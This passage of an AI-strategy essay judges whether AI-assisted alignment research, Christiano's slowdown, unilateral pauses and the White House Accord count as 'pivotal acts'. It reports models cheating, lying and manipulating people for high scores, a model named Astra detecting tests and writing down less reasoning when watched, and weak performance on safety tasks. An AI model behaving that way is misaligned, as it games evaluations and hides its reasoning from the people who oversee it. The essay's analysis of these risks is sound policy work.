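Many AI developers hope that AI will solve alignment for them. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an early and careful version of this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treated a language model as a text predictor. Given the opening of a paper that an excellent alignment researcher might have written, the model may supply the rest. They warned that if the model assigns the highest probability to an AI having written such a brilliant paper, it will predict what that AI would write, and that AI might be hostile. They therefore suggested asking only for work that people could plausibly have produced.

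By 2026 AI systems were doing much more than finishing documents. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Human staff supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is consistent with the estimate.

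Some economists and technologists expect less. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out the writer Ramez Naam's argument from September that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each further gain would take more computing power and money than the last. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up. METR's report has since undercut that last point, but not the one about rising costs, which the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also made.

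Either way, faster AI research is not the same as faster alignment research. Suppose alignment would take A years at the human pace, and a lethal AI would take C years. If AI speeds up alignment work by a factor of a, and work on making AI more capable by a factor of c, alignment comes first only when

A/a < C/c

If alignment takes 20 years (A) and lethal AI takes 5 (C), doubling the speed of both shortens those times to 10 years and two and a half. Lethal AI still arrives first. For alignment to come first, it would have to speed up more than four times as much as progress toward lethal AI.

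Recent evidence on that ratio is not encouraging. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Christiano argued in his November lectures that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. This is a particular problem for alignment research, where people can often judge an answer only by whether it convinces them, so a model that pursues a high score may learn to be convincing.

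One more project that uses AI for alignment is not pivotal on the large-pool test, because the field has many other contributors and the large laboratories already do this work. The fifty uploaded researchers passed partly because the world would otherwise have had no uploads, but in 2026 the world would have AI researchers without the new project.

If all the AI-assisted alignment research of the next few years, taken together, solved the problem in time, and people working unaided would have failed, it would have made nearly all the difference. It could then count as pivotal on Arbital's definition, as eighty one-point cards can. The suddenness and unity conditions would both exclude it, because dozens of teams would have done the work over several years. It would meet those conditions only if one developer set a very capable system to work and had a sound solution within days. That would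 be Arbital's upload example with AI in place of the uploads, except that the developer would have to trust an AI before knowing how to align one.

### Christiano's slowdown

Christiano gave his three public lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself. A few days later he repeated his main proposal in an interview. Patel (2026) summarised it in *Paul Christiano* as a proposal that AI laboratories pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

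Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. He mainly worries that laboratories will need to stop in the middle of an intelligence explosion and be unable to. If another country has stolen the weights by then, a laboratory that stops gives that country the lead. He wants laboratories to slow down now so that they have the security, governance and risk management to slow or stop later.

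The slowdown would therefore help mainly by making a second, later decision more likely. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of avoiding a takeover if the laboratories never brake and an 80% chance if they brake in time. If the slowdown raises the chance that they do so from 10% to 60%, it raises humanity's chance from 53% to 68%. A gain of 15 percentage points is large for a few months' work, but it falls in the wide range between 1 point and 80 that Arbital leaves unclassified.

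The security might also be unattainable. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* includes a warning that a model running in commercial data centres worldwide seems impossible to protect from a determined state. A model that a laboratory keeps for its own use has a better chance of staying secure.

Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how long it must last. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Responding to a later essay by Amodei, Lifland wrote that getting the risk very low would take many years. In the exponential model, a two-year slowdown is long enough 63% of the time if alignment takes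 two years on average, but only 10% of the time if it takes 20. Amodei and Lifland could therefore use the same definition and still disagree about whether the same slowdown counts as a pivotal act.

They also differ about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind the American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. On this account, much of China's speed comes from following American work closely, so the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead because China would slow down too. That may well be right, but it doesn't address Lifland's view that the lead is far too short for the work that has to fit into it.

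Estimating the effect also requires knowing what the act is. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean or how to enforce it. Christiano's version is more definite than most because it specifies what the laboratories should stop and when they may start again.

An industry-wide slowdown fails the unity condition, and it isn't sudden either, since it would last until security improves. One company could pause alone, though. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a plan in which a single leading laboratory stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. He thought this would be much easier than a joint pause in one respect, because the company could define the pause to suit its own teams. The announcement would be one act by one agent on one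 day. But if no other company followed, the pause would soon end and would have changed little. If they all followed, most of the effect would come from their decisions, and the first company's pause would count as pivotal only if it were credited with those too.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

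An auditor's finding that a model is dangerous helps only if the company then holds the model back. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests on its model Astra. The testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when it detected that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

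The pause was expensive, so companies will clearly make some sacrifices without being asked. But a company that holds back for long loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez also pointed to OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, under which the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. A commitment with that exception gives little protection against the most reckless developer.

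The Accord's effect looks even smaller when measured against the baseline. On 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, Amodei had proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic's systems that its employees have, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to do the same. So at least two of the six companies were already planning something like outside audits, and those audits can't count as effects of the Accord.

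As it stands, the Accord fails all four definitions because its effect is too small, although the ceremony was a short, distinct event. It might turn out to be a useful first step if auditors gained the power to block a release, or if governments based a treaty's inspections on the same standards. But almost any reform could be a first step towards something, and Yudkowsky's large-pool test is meant to stop people from counting such possibilities at full value.

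### Definitions and disputed facts

Whether the halt and AI-assisted alignment research as a whole count as pivotal acts can depend on the definition. If everyone agreed that both would work, they would be pivotal under Arbital's wording, but not under a definition that requires the act to be sudden, and usually not under one that requires unity. More evidence about chips, inspections or alignment could not settle that disagreement.

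To decide whether the slowdown or the threats of sabotage would be pivotal, people who look only at the effect need to know how long alignment will take, how far behind China is, and whether states can detect one another's projects. Kokotajlo and Erdil have different forecasts, so they might reasonably disagree about whether a slowdown in 2027 would be pivotal. Someone who also requires a single agent can conclude that neither would be pivotal without answering these questions. That conclusion would be correct by that definition, but it wouldn't help a government decide whether the slowdown was worth having.

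Whether the national project qualifies as a pivotal act depends most on which part of it counts as the act. The final use of an aligned superintelligence qualifies under any definition, but the project as a whole is neither sudden nor clearly an improvement on the baseline. A reader told that the plan "ends in a pivotal act" could easily think the whole plan is being praised, when the praise is only for its last step.

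The table treats each state or company as one agent.

| Proposal | Effect only | Effect and suddenness | Effect and unity | All three | Main factual question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Yes, if it holds | No | No, unless one standing body runs it | No | Will monitoring work until someone solves alignment? |
| Threats of sabotage | Doubtful | No | No | No | Can rivals find and stop every dangerous project without a war? |
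| National project as a whole | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | No | Is racing safer than the baseline? |
| Final use of an aligned superintelligence by that project | Yes, if used well | Yes, if used well | Yes, if used well | Yes, if used well | Would the winner avoid a harmful lock-in? |
| One more AI project on alignment | No | No | No | No | Would it add much to what laboratories already do? |
| All AI-assisted alignment research together | Yes, if it succeeds in time | No | No | No | Does AI speed up alignment more than capabilities? |
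| Christiano's slowdown | Disputed | No | No | No | Would laboratories use the time, and brake later? |
| White House Accord | No | No | No | No | Could auditors ever stop a release? |
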